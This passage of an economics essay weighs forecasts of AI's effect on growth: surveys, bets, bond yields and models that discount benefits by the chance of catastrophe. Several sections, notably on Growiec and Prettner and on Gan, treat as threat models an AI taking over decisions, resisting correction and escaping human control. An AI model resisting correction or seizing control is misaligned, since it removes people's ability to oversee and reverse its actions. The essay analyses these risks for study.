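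None of these cases shows how a take-off would go. In each, officials or company managers made a decision, other people obeyed or negotiated, and somebody could reverse the decision later. Courts, markets and human control kept working, and the government could restore Fable 5 with a letter. No decision could reverse an interruption caused by AI that people could no longer control, or by a catastrophe that destroyed the data centres or the customers. Neither has happened in four years of deployment, which is reassuring about the models of those years but much less so about models that their own developers have found hard to contain.

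## Surveys, bets and market prices

Four years of deployment can't show how a take-off would go, so an estimate that covers one has to rely partly on judgement. Economists and AI experts have given their judgements in surveys, a few people have placed bets, and bond and share prices partly reflect what investors expect. Most of these sources point to fairly ordinary growth. But bets and prices can show only so much about a take-off, because people can collect on a bet or a bond only if somebody is left to pay and money still buys something worth having.

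### What economists and AI experts expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is based on the most detailed survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. They took eight hours on average. Only about 3 percent of the almost 4,900 experts invited finished the survey, and only two of the economists came from the group chosen for being well known, such as Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, but couldn't correct for the chance that people with unusual views on AI were more willing to spend that long on the survey.

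The survey described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all software jobs of up to five days. Robot taxis can go anywhere a human driver can, and robots load a dishwasher as fast as most people.
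- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days and runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive.

These scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, but don't specify how widely people use it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US growth, with AI company employees and policy researchers grouped together as AI experts.

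| | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2025–2029, if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

Even if machines outdid people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5 percent two decades later, below the 4 percent average of the American post-war boom. Economists most often explained this by the slow spread of earlier technologies, but they also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. They expected the richest tenth of households to own 80 percent of US wealth by 2050 in the rapid scenario, a share last seen in 1939, so their growth forecast also depends on politics withstanding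 such inequality.

Parts of the survey are already out of date. By November 2026, METR's time horizon was far longer than the one-day jobs in the slow scenario, although METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work. AI had also solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which Moll and Imas cite as a sign of exploding capabilities. That result is hard to reconcile with a world where people make almost all the breakthroughs. Robots are much further behind. A 39 percent chance of slow progress now looks too high for cognitive work, but lowering it might barely change the growth forecasts. A separate expert panel from February 2026, which Karger and colleagues compared with their own results, thought rapid progress more likely but gave similar economic forecasts.

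### How the survey handled catastrophe

Karger and colleagues told respondents to enter −100 percent if they thought the growth question would lose its meaning, for example because human economic activity had ceased. The forecasts are therefore unconditional in principle, unlike those of CBO or the Anthropic Institute, but the format of the answers hides most of the risk of catastrophe.

Respondents gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth, the rates they thought the economy had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of falling below. For 2025 to 2029, the economists' median answers were 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0 percent. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, an economist who would give these answers if catastrophe were impossible, but who sees an 8 percent chance of human extinction before 2030, should answer about 0.1, 2.4 and 3.9 percent, which readers would mistake for slight worry about a recession.

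A respondent would give −100 as the lowest answer, the 10th percentile, only if they saw at least a 10 percent chance that economic activity would cease. Karger and colleagues report the median respondent, so −100 would not appear in the published figures unless about half the group gave it. In the rapid scenario, the economists' median 10th percentile for growth in the late 2040s was 1.0 percent. If they followed the instruction, at least half of them put the chance that economic activity ceases by then below 10 percent, but the published medians don't distinguish 9 percent from zero.

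A disaster from which people recover is even harder to detect in the answers. The survey asked about growth from 2025 to 2030 and from 2045 to 2050, so neither period would include a collapse in 2033. Rebuilding might even speed up growth in the late 2040s.

Karger and colleagues got the 14 percent for rapid progress by asking how likely each scenario was to win a vote at the end of 2030, in which a panel of experts would pick the best match for the world around them. The question assumes that there will still be experts to vote. "Rapid" was also the fastest option, so AI that barely meets that description and AI that far exceeds it would get the same label.

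*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, reports that some economists mentioned existential risk, social collapse and war, especially in the rapid scenario. Some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure, or that the United States would still exist.

### Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about economics

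Tom Cunningham compiled published forecasts of AI's effect on growth between 2025 and 2035, and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. He thinks Acemoglu and the AI executives would largely agree on the economics if they expected AI to be equally capable. We can test this with the survey, because respondents gave both the probability of each scenario and the growth they expected in it.

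Karger and colleagues split the total variation in the economists' answers into four parts:

| Source of variation | Growth 2025–2029 | Growth 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% |
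| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economy mattered more than 50 times as much as disagreement about AI progress. For 2025 to 2029, the economists' median forecasts were growth of 2.0 percent with slow progress, 2.6 percent with moderate progress and 3.3 percent with rapid progress. Two economists who accepted these medians would differ by only 1.3 points, even if one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress. Within the rapid scenario alone, the middle half of the economists' forecasts ran from 2.9 to 4.5 percent, a range of 1.6 points.

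This is good evidence about economists' views, but it doesn't settle why they differ from those of AI companies. Dario Amodei's figure of 10 to 15 percent is far above what the median economist would forecast even if certain of rapid progress. The two could disagree about economics, or Amodei could have in mind AI well beyond the survey's description, which the method would also count as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have imagined different abilities under the same label and that their sample may lack the most extreme views on AI progress. They think the first problem was small, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster cognitive progress and slower progress in robotics.

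Moll and Imas's disagreement is clearly about economics, since they accept the explosion in capabilities and still expect single-digit growth. They suspect that people in AI generalise from their immediate surroundings to the whole economy, or find the mathematics of growth theory too attractive. Economists may have the opposite bias. The survey displayed past growth prominently next to each question, which Karger and colleagues think may have pulled the answers towards the historical trend.

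If forecasters disagreed mainly about AI, better tests of AI models would bring their forecasts closer together. A disagreement about economics lasts until people have used very capable AI for several years, which can happen only if the stable deployment period continues.

### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026, Moll and a second sceptic, Andrew Ho, bet against three people who think very fast growth is reasonably likely: the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the three win if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The peak must be at least a year old, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population.

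Moll and Ho are risking $240,000 to win $60,000 by betting against fast growth. At these four-to-one odds, the other side breaks even on average if the probability of fast growth is 20 percent. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) judged both sides sincere and sided with Moll. The bet's growth threshold is so high that even the extreme Anthropic Institute scenario, with GDP growth of 15.4 percent in the year to 2030, would barely reach it after adjusting for population growth. If Moll and Ho win, growth could therefore have been 2 percent or 12 percent.

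The simplest reading of the odds is that MacAskill's side puts the probability above 20 percent and Moll's side puts it below. But this assumes that a dollar is worth the same to them whoever wins. If a dollar after fast growth is worth v times as much as a dollar without it, the bet breaks even at

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + 4v)

| Value of a dollar after fast growth (v) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
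| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 71% |

If everyone becomes rich, winning 40,000 dollars matters less, so someone betting on fast growth should want better odds. The effect is small here because the bet settles as soon as official figures show a first year of 15 percent growth. If a dollar loses value in proportion to how much richer people have become, v is 0.87 at that point and the break-even probability is 22 percent. MacAskill may even value the money more after fast growth, because Moll would pay MacAskill's winnings to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks.

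The possibility of catastrophe distorts the odds more. A bettor might see a 15 percent chance of fast growth, a 60 percent chance of slower growth and a 25 percent chance that a catastrophe comes before either side has won. Nobody pays in the last case, so the bettor ignores it. Fast growth then accounts for 15 of the remaining 75 points, or 20 percent, so the bettor would consider odds of four to one fair despite thinking fast growth only 15 percent likely. If the government stops publishing the figures, the terms allow a neutral arbiter to decide the bet, but that assumes there is still an arbiter and some use for the money after a catastrophe.

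Someone who bets that a catastrophe will happen has to be paid in advance. For example, a sceptic might give them 100 dollars today in return for 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, in ten years if the world is still intact. This is a loan at about 7 percent interest after inflation. If the borrower could have borrowed elsewhere at 2 percent, accepting makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe within the decade is above 39 percent. The same reasoning applies to ordinary loans, so interest rates might show whether lenders and borrowers expect the world to change completely.

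### Why expecting a take-off should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would rise as soon as people came to expect either explosive growth or extinction. A person who expects to be ten times richer in 2040, or dead by then, has little reason to save today and might prefer to borrow. If many people thought either way, lenders would be scarce and borrowers would have to offer higher rates.

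The simplest version of their argument uses a standard formula:

real interest rate = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here g is the expected growth of consumption, and ρ measures impatience, including the chance of not being alive to enjoy the money. σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, which Chow and colleagues described in 2023 as close to actual rates in rich countries. Growth of 30 percent gives a rate of 31 percent. That rate depends heavily on σ, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. It would be 16 percent with σ at 2 and 151 percent with σ at 0.2, though all of these rates would be extraordinary.

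Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made the original version of the argument in a January 2023 forum post. They pointed out that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

Evidence that growth and interest rates move together comes from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields are real rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher yields were followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. Chow and colleagues found a similar link using professional forecasts from 89 countries, and again using patents to identify changes in expected growth.

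This record provides little evidence about a take-off. The US data begin in 1999, so they contain only one non-overlapping 20-year period. Good investment opportunities raise both growth and the demand for loans, which could produce the same pattern without anyone saving less. Expected growth was nowhere near 30 percent in any country in the data.

### Why low rates prove less than they seem to

The 31 percent in the example assumes that everybody is certain of explosive growth. A mere chance of it raises rates far less. Andrews and Farboodi give a formula that shows this in *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). They consider two extremes, which they call "doom" and "bliss": extinction, and growth so fast that it ends scarcity. In both, extra money becomes useless, so a lender cares only about the futures in which neither has happened. If p is the chance of doom or bliss before a bond matures,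 then roughly

addition to the yearly interest rate = −ln(1 − p) ÷ years to maturity

| Chance of doom or bliss before the bond matures | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 75% | 13.9 points | 4.6 points |

A one-in-four chance that money becomes useless within 30 years would therefore add only one percentage point to a 30-year rate. Economists couldn't detect that increase because they don't know what the rate would have been without AI. Government borrowing, inflation risk and the cost of building data centres can all move real rates by similar amounts. Low rates are good evidence that investors as a group aren't close to certain of a take-off within ten years, but weak evidence against a 10 or 25 percent chance within 30 years.

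Another obstacle is that interest rates would rise whether lenders expected AI to bring abundance or extinction. Even a rise clearly caused by AI wouldn't show which they expected, and the two have opposite implications for an estimate of economic effects.

Andrews and Farboodi looked for changes in US Treasury yields around major AI releases by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In their model, this means the average release led investors to expect slower growth, or to lower their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.13 percentage points, or some of each.

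Model releases probably did not cause all of this. If investors were revising only the chance of doom or bliss, the 15 releases together would have lowered their estimate of the annual chance by about 2 percentage points. Unless other news raised that estimate between releases, it must have started at 2 percent a year or more, and 2 percent a year amounts to a 45 percent chance over 30 years. Few investors spoke or acted as if they believed that. Inflation and central bank policy also moved bond yields a great deal in those two years, and with only 15 events, some of that movement could have coincided with AI releases by chance. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that their statistical tests for long-term bonds treat the release dates as random.

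Other economists doubt that fast growth would raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. In the same model, the extra return that investors demand on shares over safe assets grows from 6 to more than 20 percent. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) found that expecting transformative AI could push rates up long before it arrives. The two models give opposite results, so the effect on rates depends on what else AI is assumed to do.

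Chow and colleagues' equations allow rates to fall, because uncertainty makes people save as a precaution. With the parameter values used above, the yearly standard deviation of average consumption would have to be almost 50 percent to cancel the effect of 11 percent growth, which is hardly believable for a whole country. But the risk to one person's consumption can be far larger than the risk to the average. A worker who fears losing a job to AI has reason to save even when the economy is booming, and Chow and colleagues accept that such personal risks lower rates.

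Another objection, made in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". People soon tire of more of the same goods, but may not tire of new ones. If they could buy an extra 50 years of healthy life from AI medicine in 2045, they might save hard for it however rich they expected to be. Chow and colleagues concede this, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell, but note that expected extinction would still raise rates.

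### Who can profit from being right

Market prices usually reflect what a few well-informed people know, because those people can profit when prices are wrong. An investor who learns that a company has hidden its losses can bet against its shares and collect when the truth comes out. An investor who is sure that AI will end scarcity or kill everyone in 2035 could bet that interest rates will rise. But that bet pays only if rates rise before 2035, early enough for the investor to spend the money, which requires many other people to reach the same conclusion and stop saving. If they do so only in the last month, the investor gains almost nothing despite being right about AI.

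The investor could instead save less and spend more now. A few thousand people doing this would not noticeably change the world's supply of savings. Long-term interest rates could therefore stay low even if the best-informed people expected a take-off soon, which makes low rates weaker evidence for long timelines.

The problem is less severe for a take-off after which people still own property. Investors who expect one can buy shares in AI and chip companies and hope to spend the gains during the take-off or after it. But share prices are hard to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth raises future profits but also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today, while a risk of extinction lowers share prices. Investors who value Anthropic at about 2 trillion dollars are pricing the futures in which its shareholders can still collect returns. A higher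 chance of disaster could lower that price slightly, or better prospects in the good futures could offset the fall entirely.

Surveys avoid this problem. Karger and colleagues paid experts 100 dollars an hour and offered prizes for the best explanations, so respondents lost nothing by reporting a risk of catastrophe, though they also had nothing to gain from being accurate. Reputation gives forecasters only a weak incentive to be accurate. A forecaster who gives catastrophe a 2 percent chance each year looks slightly worse after each safe year than a colleague who gives it none, and would have no chance to benefit from being right if catastrophe came.

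One partial remedy is to ask forecasters about earlier signs that people can check before a take-off. In the spring of 2026, for example, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked them to predict the length of software task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Asked when AI would reach eight hours, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The year-end forecasts can soon be scored, but a good score would show skill at predicting software tests, not at predicting whether people will keep control of AI.

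## Calculating with a chance that deployment ends early

To turn a conditional estimate into an unconditional one, a forecaster needs a hazard rate, the chance that the stable deployment period ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. With a constant hazard rate h, the period has a (1−h)^t chance of lasting t years. Each year's benefit counts only if the period has lasted that long, so over ten years

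expected benefit = b₁(1−h) + b₂(1−h)² + … + b₁₀(1−h)¹⁰

where b₁ is AI's benefit in the first year, b₂ its benefit in the second, and so on. The factory owner in the first section did the same sum for a fire that could come only after year five. Here the fire can come in any year.

### A ten-year example

The table illustrates how much of the ten-year total remains at four hazard rates and is not a forecast. It doesn't discount the future, so a benefit in year ten is worth as much as one in year one. It also assumes that an interruption eliminates AI's benefit in the year it happens and every later year.

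| Pattern of benefits | 1% hazard | 5% hazard | 10% hazard | 20% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same every year | 95% | 76% | 59% | 36% |
| Rising in equal steps (1, 2, 3 … 10) | 93% | 70% | 50% | 25% |
| Doubling every year | 91% | 63% | 39% | 14% |
| Chance that the period lasts all ten years | 90% | 60% | 35% | 11% |

Later benefits lose more of their expected value because deployment has to last through more years of risk to deliver them. At a 20 percent annual hazard, the first year's benefit has an 80 percent chance of arriving and the tenth year's has an 11 percent chance. If benefits are the same every year, the average unit of benefit arrives after 5.5 years. If they rise in equal steps, it arrives after seven years, and the last three years supply 27 of the 55 units. Forecasts of AI's effects mostly look like the second or third row, since firms take time to adopt the technology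 and the technology keeps improving.

The timing of an interruption within the year also matters when the hazard is high. If interruptions come only at the end of a year, after people have received that year's benefit, the figures in the first row rise from 76 to 80 percent at a 5 percent hazard and from 36 to 45 percent at a 20 percent hazard.

Forecasters often give one probability for a whole period. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, converts between the two by adding up the hazard over time to get a cumulative hazard H, and then using

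probability = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month gives an H of 0.12 after a year, which means the probability of interruption by then is about 11 percent. Conversely, a 40 percent chance of interruption within ten years implies a hazard of about 0.05 a year.

### Hazards that rise with capability

A constant rate is a poor fit for AI if the same abilities bring both benefits and dangers. Jones (2023) notes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that the futures in which AI raises living standards most are also those in which it seems most likely to threaten human existence.

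Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost all cognitive work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project. The hazard rises from about 0.005 a month to 1.2 a month, which would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe within one month if it stayed constant. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Gan chose this steep rise rather than estimating it, but it shows how a record of low risk could mislead people until very late.

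An estimate can be much lower if faster progress is also more dangerous. Suppose that AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast, and that ten stable years would bring total benefits of 10 units on the slow path and 100 on the fast one, with the yearly benefit rising in equal steps on both. Suppose also that the hazard is equally likely to be 1 percent or 20 percent a year. If the hazard is independent of speed, the forecaster can multiply the average benefit, 55 units, by the average share expected to remain, 59 percent, and get 32 units. But if fast progress causes the high hazard, the expected benefit is about 9 units on the slow path and 25 on the fast one, for an average of 17.

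The conditional estimate also falls, for the reason given in the first section. After ten stable years, the probability of the slow path would be 89 percent, so a forecaster who assumes that much stability should expect about 20 units rather than 55.

Faster progress doesn't always increase the total danger. Gan separates state hazard, the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, from step hazard, the danger of moving to a more capable one. State hazard builds up every month, while step hazard depends only on how far capability advances. Slowing down therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless people use the extra time to make AI safer.

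Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, reach a related conclusion about technology in general. Faster progress may raise the yearly risk of catastrophe in the short run but lower the chance that one ever happens, because society spends less time at each dangerous stage and sooner becomes rich enough to pay for safety. In the 2025 version, they add that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may well be high. Even if this holds for AI, a ten-year estimate depends mostly on the short run, when faster progress may still raise the yearly risk.

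### What follows an interruption

The formula so far treats every interruption as a permanent return to an economy without AI. A more general version is

expected benefit in year t = chance of stability until t × benefit if stable + chance of an earlier end × average benefit after that end

The second part can be positive, zero or negative. If benefits would have risen in equal steps, three kinds of interruption leave these shares of the ten-year total:

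| What an interruption does | 5% hazard | 20% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Stops AI use and progress for that year only | 91% | 67% |
| Freezes AI's benefits at the level already reached | 82% | 47% |
| Ends AI's benefits for good | 70% | 25% |

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in 2026 was milder than any of these.

A pause may also make later years safer. In one of Gan's plans, an AI company spends a year on safety research alone, then resumes development but keeps most of its computing power on safety research. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so a two-year forecast would show them losing all the service value they would otherwise have had, while a five-year forecast would show a loss of only 13 percent. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 8 percent depends on how much protection safety research provides, which Gan says nobody has measured.

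A catastrophe can destroy far more output than AI adds. Suppose that output would otherwise stay constant and that AI's benefit rises in equal steps to 10 percent of GDP in year ten. Over ten stable years, AI adds 0.55 of one year's GDP. If AI also brings a 1 percent yearly hazard of ending all production, its expected benefit falls to 0.51, and the expected loss of ordinary output is 0.53. AI's expected contribution is then slightly below zero. Weighting only the benefits by the chance of survival leaves out the lost ordinary output, which is almost all of the loss.

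The error is in the opposite direction if the stable period ends in explosive growth that people control and share in. A forecaster can't tell from a single hazard rate covering both this and extinction whether to raise or lower the estimate, so each kind of ending needs its own probability.

### Means, medians and low quantiles

Once a forecaster has a probability for each outcome, the estimate still depends on how to summarise them. Take these invented odds for the size of the economy after ten years, compared with today:

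| Outcome | Probability | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe stops production | 5% | 0 |
| Disruption, with no growth overall | 15% | 1.00 |
| Growth of 2 percent a year | 50% | 1.22 |
| Growth of 5 percent a year | 25% | 1.63 |
| Growth of 30 percent a year | 5% | 13.8 |

Three possible summaries are the mean, the median and a low quantile such as the 10th percentile. Small changes to the odds affect them very differently:

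| | Mean | Median | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds as above | 1.86 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Explosive growth is 50 percent a year instead of 30 | 4.05 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Explosive growth is impossible, and its 5 percent moves to growth of 5 percent a year | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Catastrophe has a 12 percent chance, taken from growth of 2 percent a year | 1.77 | 1.22 | 0 |

The mean depends heavily on the explosive-growth row, which is the least certain. Explosive growth has a one-in-twenty chance but accounts for 37 percent of the mean in the first case and 71 percent in the second, so two forecasters who agree on the other 95 percent of the probability can publish very different means. The mean is therefore a poor conservative estimate, although it is the only one of the three that uses every outcome.

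Extreme outcomes in either direction barely affect the median. It is a reasonable estimate of what will probably happen, but a forecaster could raise the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 25 percent, again by lowering the chance of 2 percent growth, and the median would stay the same.

A low quantile is closest to what people usually mean by a cautious figure. But, as in the survey of economists, it does not reflect any catastrophe less likely than its cut-off, so anyone who reports it should also report the probability of catastrophe.

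Calculating any of these summaries from a list of scenarios, such as the one in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, requires deciding how likely each scenario is.

### Jones's model of growth against extinction

Using mean output also assumes that an extra dollar is equally valuable however rich people are. Economists usually assume that it matters less to richer people, so they measure well-being by utility, a number that rises with consumption at a falling rate. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones uses utility to ask how long people should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone.

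In the simpler version, running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and leaves a survival chance of e^(−δT), where g is the growth rate and δ the yearly risk of extinction. To keep the mathematics short, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. One more year of AI is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, where people consume around 40,000 dollars a year and a typical value for a year of life is 250,000 dollars. A 1 percent risk then costs the equivalent of 6 percent of consumption, which is less than growth of 10 percent brings. A 2 percent risk costs 12 percent, so people should never switch the AI on.

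As people get richer, v rises, because staying alive becomes more valuable relative to further consumption. How fast it rises depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion. If γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is 2, Jones's utility function is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and equals 1 today. Utility is then bounded, rising from 6 today to 6.5 if consumption doubles, and never exceeding 7.

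| With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best time to run the AI | 40 years | 4.5 years | 2.4 years |
| Rise in consumption | 55-fold | 57% | 27% |
| Chance of extinction | 33% | 4% | 2% |

In a second version, the AI poses a single, immediate risk of extinction, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking when the alternative is 2 percent growth without AI.

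| Highest acceptable risk | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raises growth to 10 percent | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| AI makes consumption infinite at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| AI raises growth to 10 percent and halves death rates | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2, infinite consumption raises utility only from 6 to 7, so people whose economy would otherwise stand still should accept a risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, after discounting, which reduces the limit to one in 14, or 7.1 percent. Longer lives raise the limit so much because years of life, unlike consumption, don't lose value as people get more of them.

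When utility is bounded, explosive growth can no longer dominate the average. Applying 7 − 1/c to the invented odds in the previous section of the calculation gives an expected utility of 5.93. This is slightly below today's 6, even though mean output is 86 percent above today's, because the 5 percent chance of catastrophe outweighs all the growth. Raising explosive growth from 30 to 50 percent a year more than doubles mean output but adds less than 0.01 to expected utility.

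Jones leaves out safety research and the possibility of waiting until the risk is lower. In the model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think the extinction risk is much worse, and counting it as worse would lower every limit in the table.

### Growiec and Prettner's take-over scenarios

In Jones's second version, AI either kills everyone at the start or is safe for good. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for extinction long after a successful start. They split the danger into four steps: transformative AI arrives (p₁), it takes over important decisions (p₂), its goals conflict with human welfare (p₃), or its goals are good at first but it resists correction when they later turn out to be wrong (p₄). The chance of doom is

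p₁ × p₂ × (p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄)

If the first two steps are certain and the other two probabilities are 30 percent each, doom has a 51 percent chance.

Growiec and Prettner assume that growth cannot explode while people make the important decisions, because people would slow it down. Growth stays at 1.75 percent a year unless there is a take-over, which raises it to 30 percent in their main case. This ties the benefits to the danger more tightly than any other model here. Someone who thinks that people could supervise a fast-growing economy, perhaps with the help of AI, would reject the assumption and the trade-off that depends on it.

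| With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate | Logarithmic utility | Bounded utility (risk aversion of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | 45% | 0.001% |
| Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | after 42 years | after 379 years |
| Extinction hazard that rises with consumption | acceptable only if it rises very slowly | never acceptable |

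In the last row, faster growth shortens human survival. With a simplified starting point, humanity's expected lifespan is proportional to 1 ÷ √(growth rate), so quadrupling the growth rate halves the expected lifespan.

The limit of one in 100,000, or 0.001 percent, is far stricter than Jones's 4.9 or 7.1 percent, although both use a risk aversion of 2. The difference comes mainly from how Growiec and Prettner scale consumption. They measure it as a multiple of the minimum that makes life worth living, and their results imply that people start at about 47,000 times that minimum. With their bounded utility function, 1 − 1/c, where c is that multiple, people already enjoy 99.998 percent of the greatest possible well-being, and a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work. Putting Jones's value of life into their equations raises the acceptable risk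 from 0.001 percent to about 8 percent.

That answer is still cautious. Growiec and Prettner report that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have put the chance of doom at about 10 to 25 percent. With logarithmic utility, where a year of life is worth a more believable 11 years of consumption, the limit is 45 percent, well above those guesses. Whether the gamble looks acceptable therefore depends on the choice between bounded and unbounded utility.

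One of their results contradicts the rest. They write that with bounded utility, people should accept a 30 percent risk of immediate extinction followed by a 30 percent risk of later extinction, if the later risk is at least 1,785 years away. But if people should refuse any immediate risk above one in 100,000, they should refuse the first risk however late the second one comes.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, with logarithmic utility, people in a fully automated economy should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. So even an economist who expects enormous growth could think that most of it should be spent on making AI safe, if spending could achieve that.

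### Gradual adoption under uncertain harm

While Jones studies whether to use a dangerous technology, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly to spread it when people can learn about the danger by waiting. In their model, the new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, each industry that has adopted it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some industries can't switch back.

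Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe, so the estimated chance of a disaster falls over time. In their example, the technology has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster. The chance of a disaster therefore starts at 1 percent a year (0.20 × 0.05). After ten safe years, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to 13 percent, and the chance of a disaster to about 0.7 percent a year.

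Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, the least dangerous ones first. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 percent and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower for the better technology here because a disaster would do more damage, and because a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

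Private firms would move faster than this, since they don't bear all the damage they cause. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes on use, or a ban in the most dangerous industries until the technology has proved safer. Estimates of AI's effect on output would therefore show much smaller gains in the first decade if governments followed the model than under actual policy.

The model fits a take-off poorly in two ways. It requires growth below the discount rate, which is 4 percent in the example, so it can't describe an economy growing at 10 or 30 percent. It also assumes that the hazard falls with every safe year, which makes sense for a technology whose dangers stay the same while people discover them. In Gan's model the hazard rises, because next year's AI can do things that this year's could not. People would then learn little about new AI systems by waiting for reassuring evidence about old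 ones, and slow adoption would delay benefits until the years when the risk is greatest.

### The objection that hazard rates are guesses

Nobody has observed a take-off ending a stable deployment period, so there is no data for estimating how often it happens. Jones calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up", and Gan says that the scenario's numbers are not estimates. An economist might reasonably object that multiplying a careful forecast by an invented probability makes the result less reliable and makes a guess look like a calculation.

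The range of published guesses supports the objection. A 75 percent chance over 18 months amounts to about 60 percent a year. Growiec and Prettner cite a forecasting website whose users in early 2025 attributed about 8 percentage points of extinction risk by 2100 to AI, or about 0.1 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly. For benefits that rise in equal steps over ten years, the higher rate would leave 2 percent of the total and the lower rate 99 percent. The higher rate applies only after a take-off has begun, so the two don't describe the same ten years. But a forecaster who doesn't know when a take-off will begin has little basis for choosing a rate between them.

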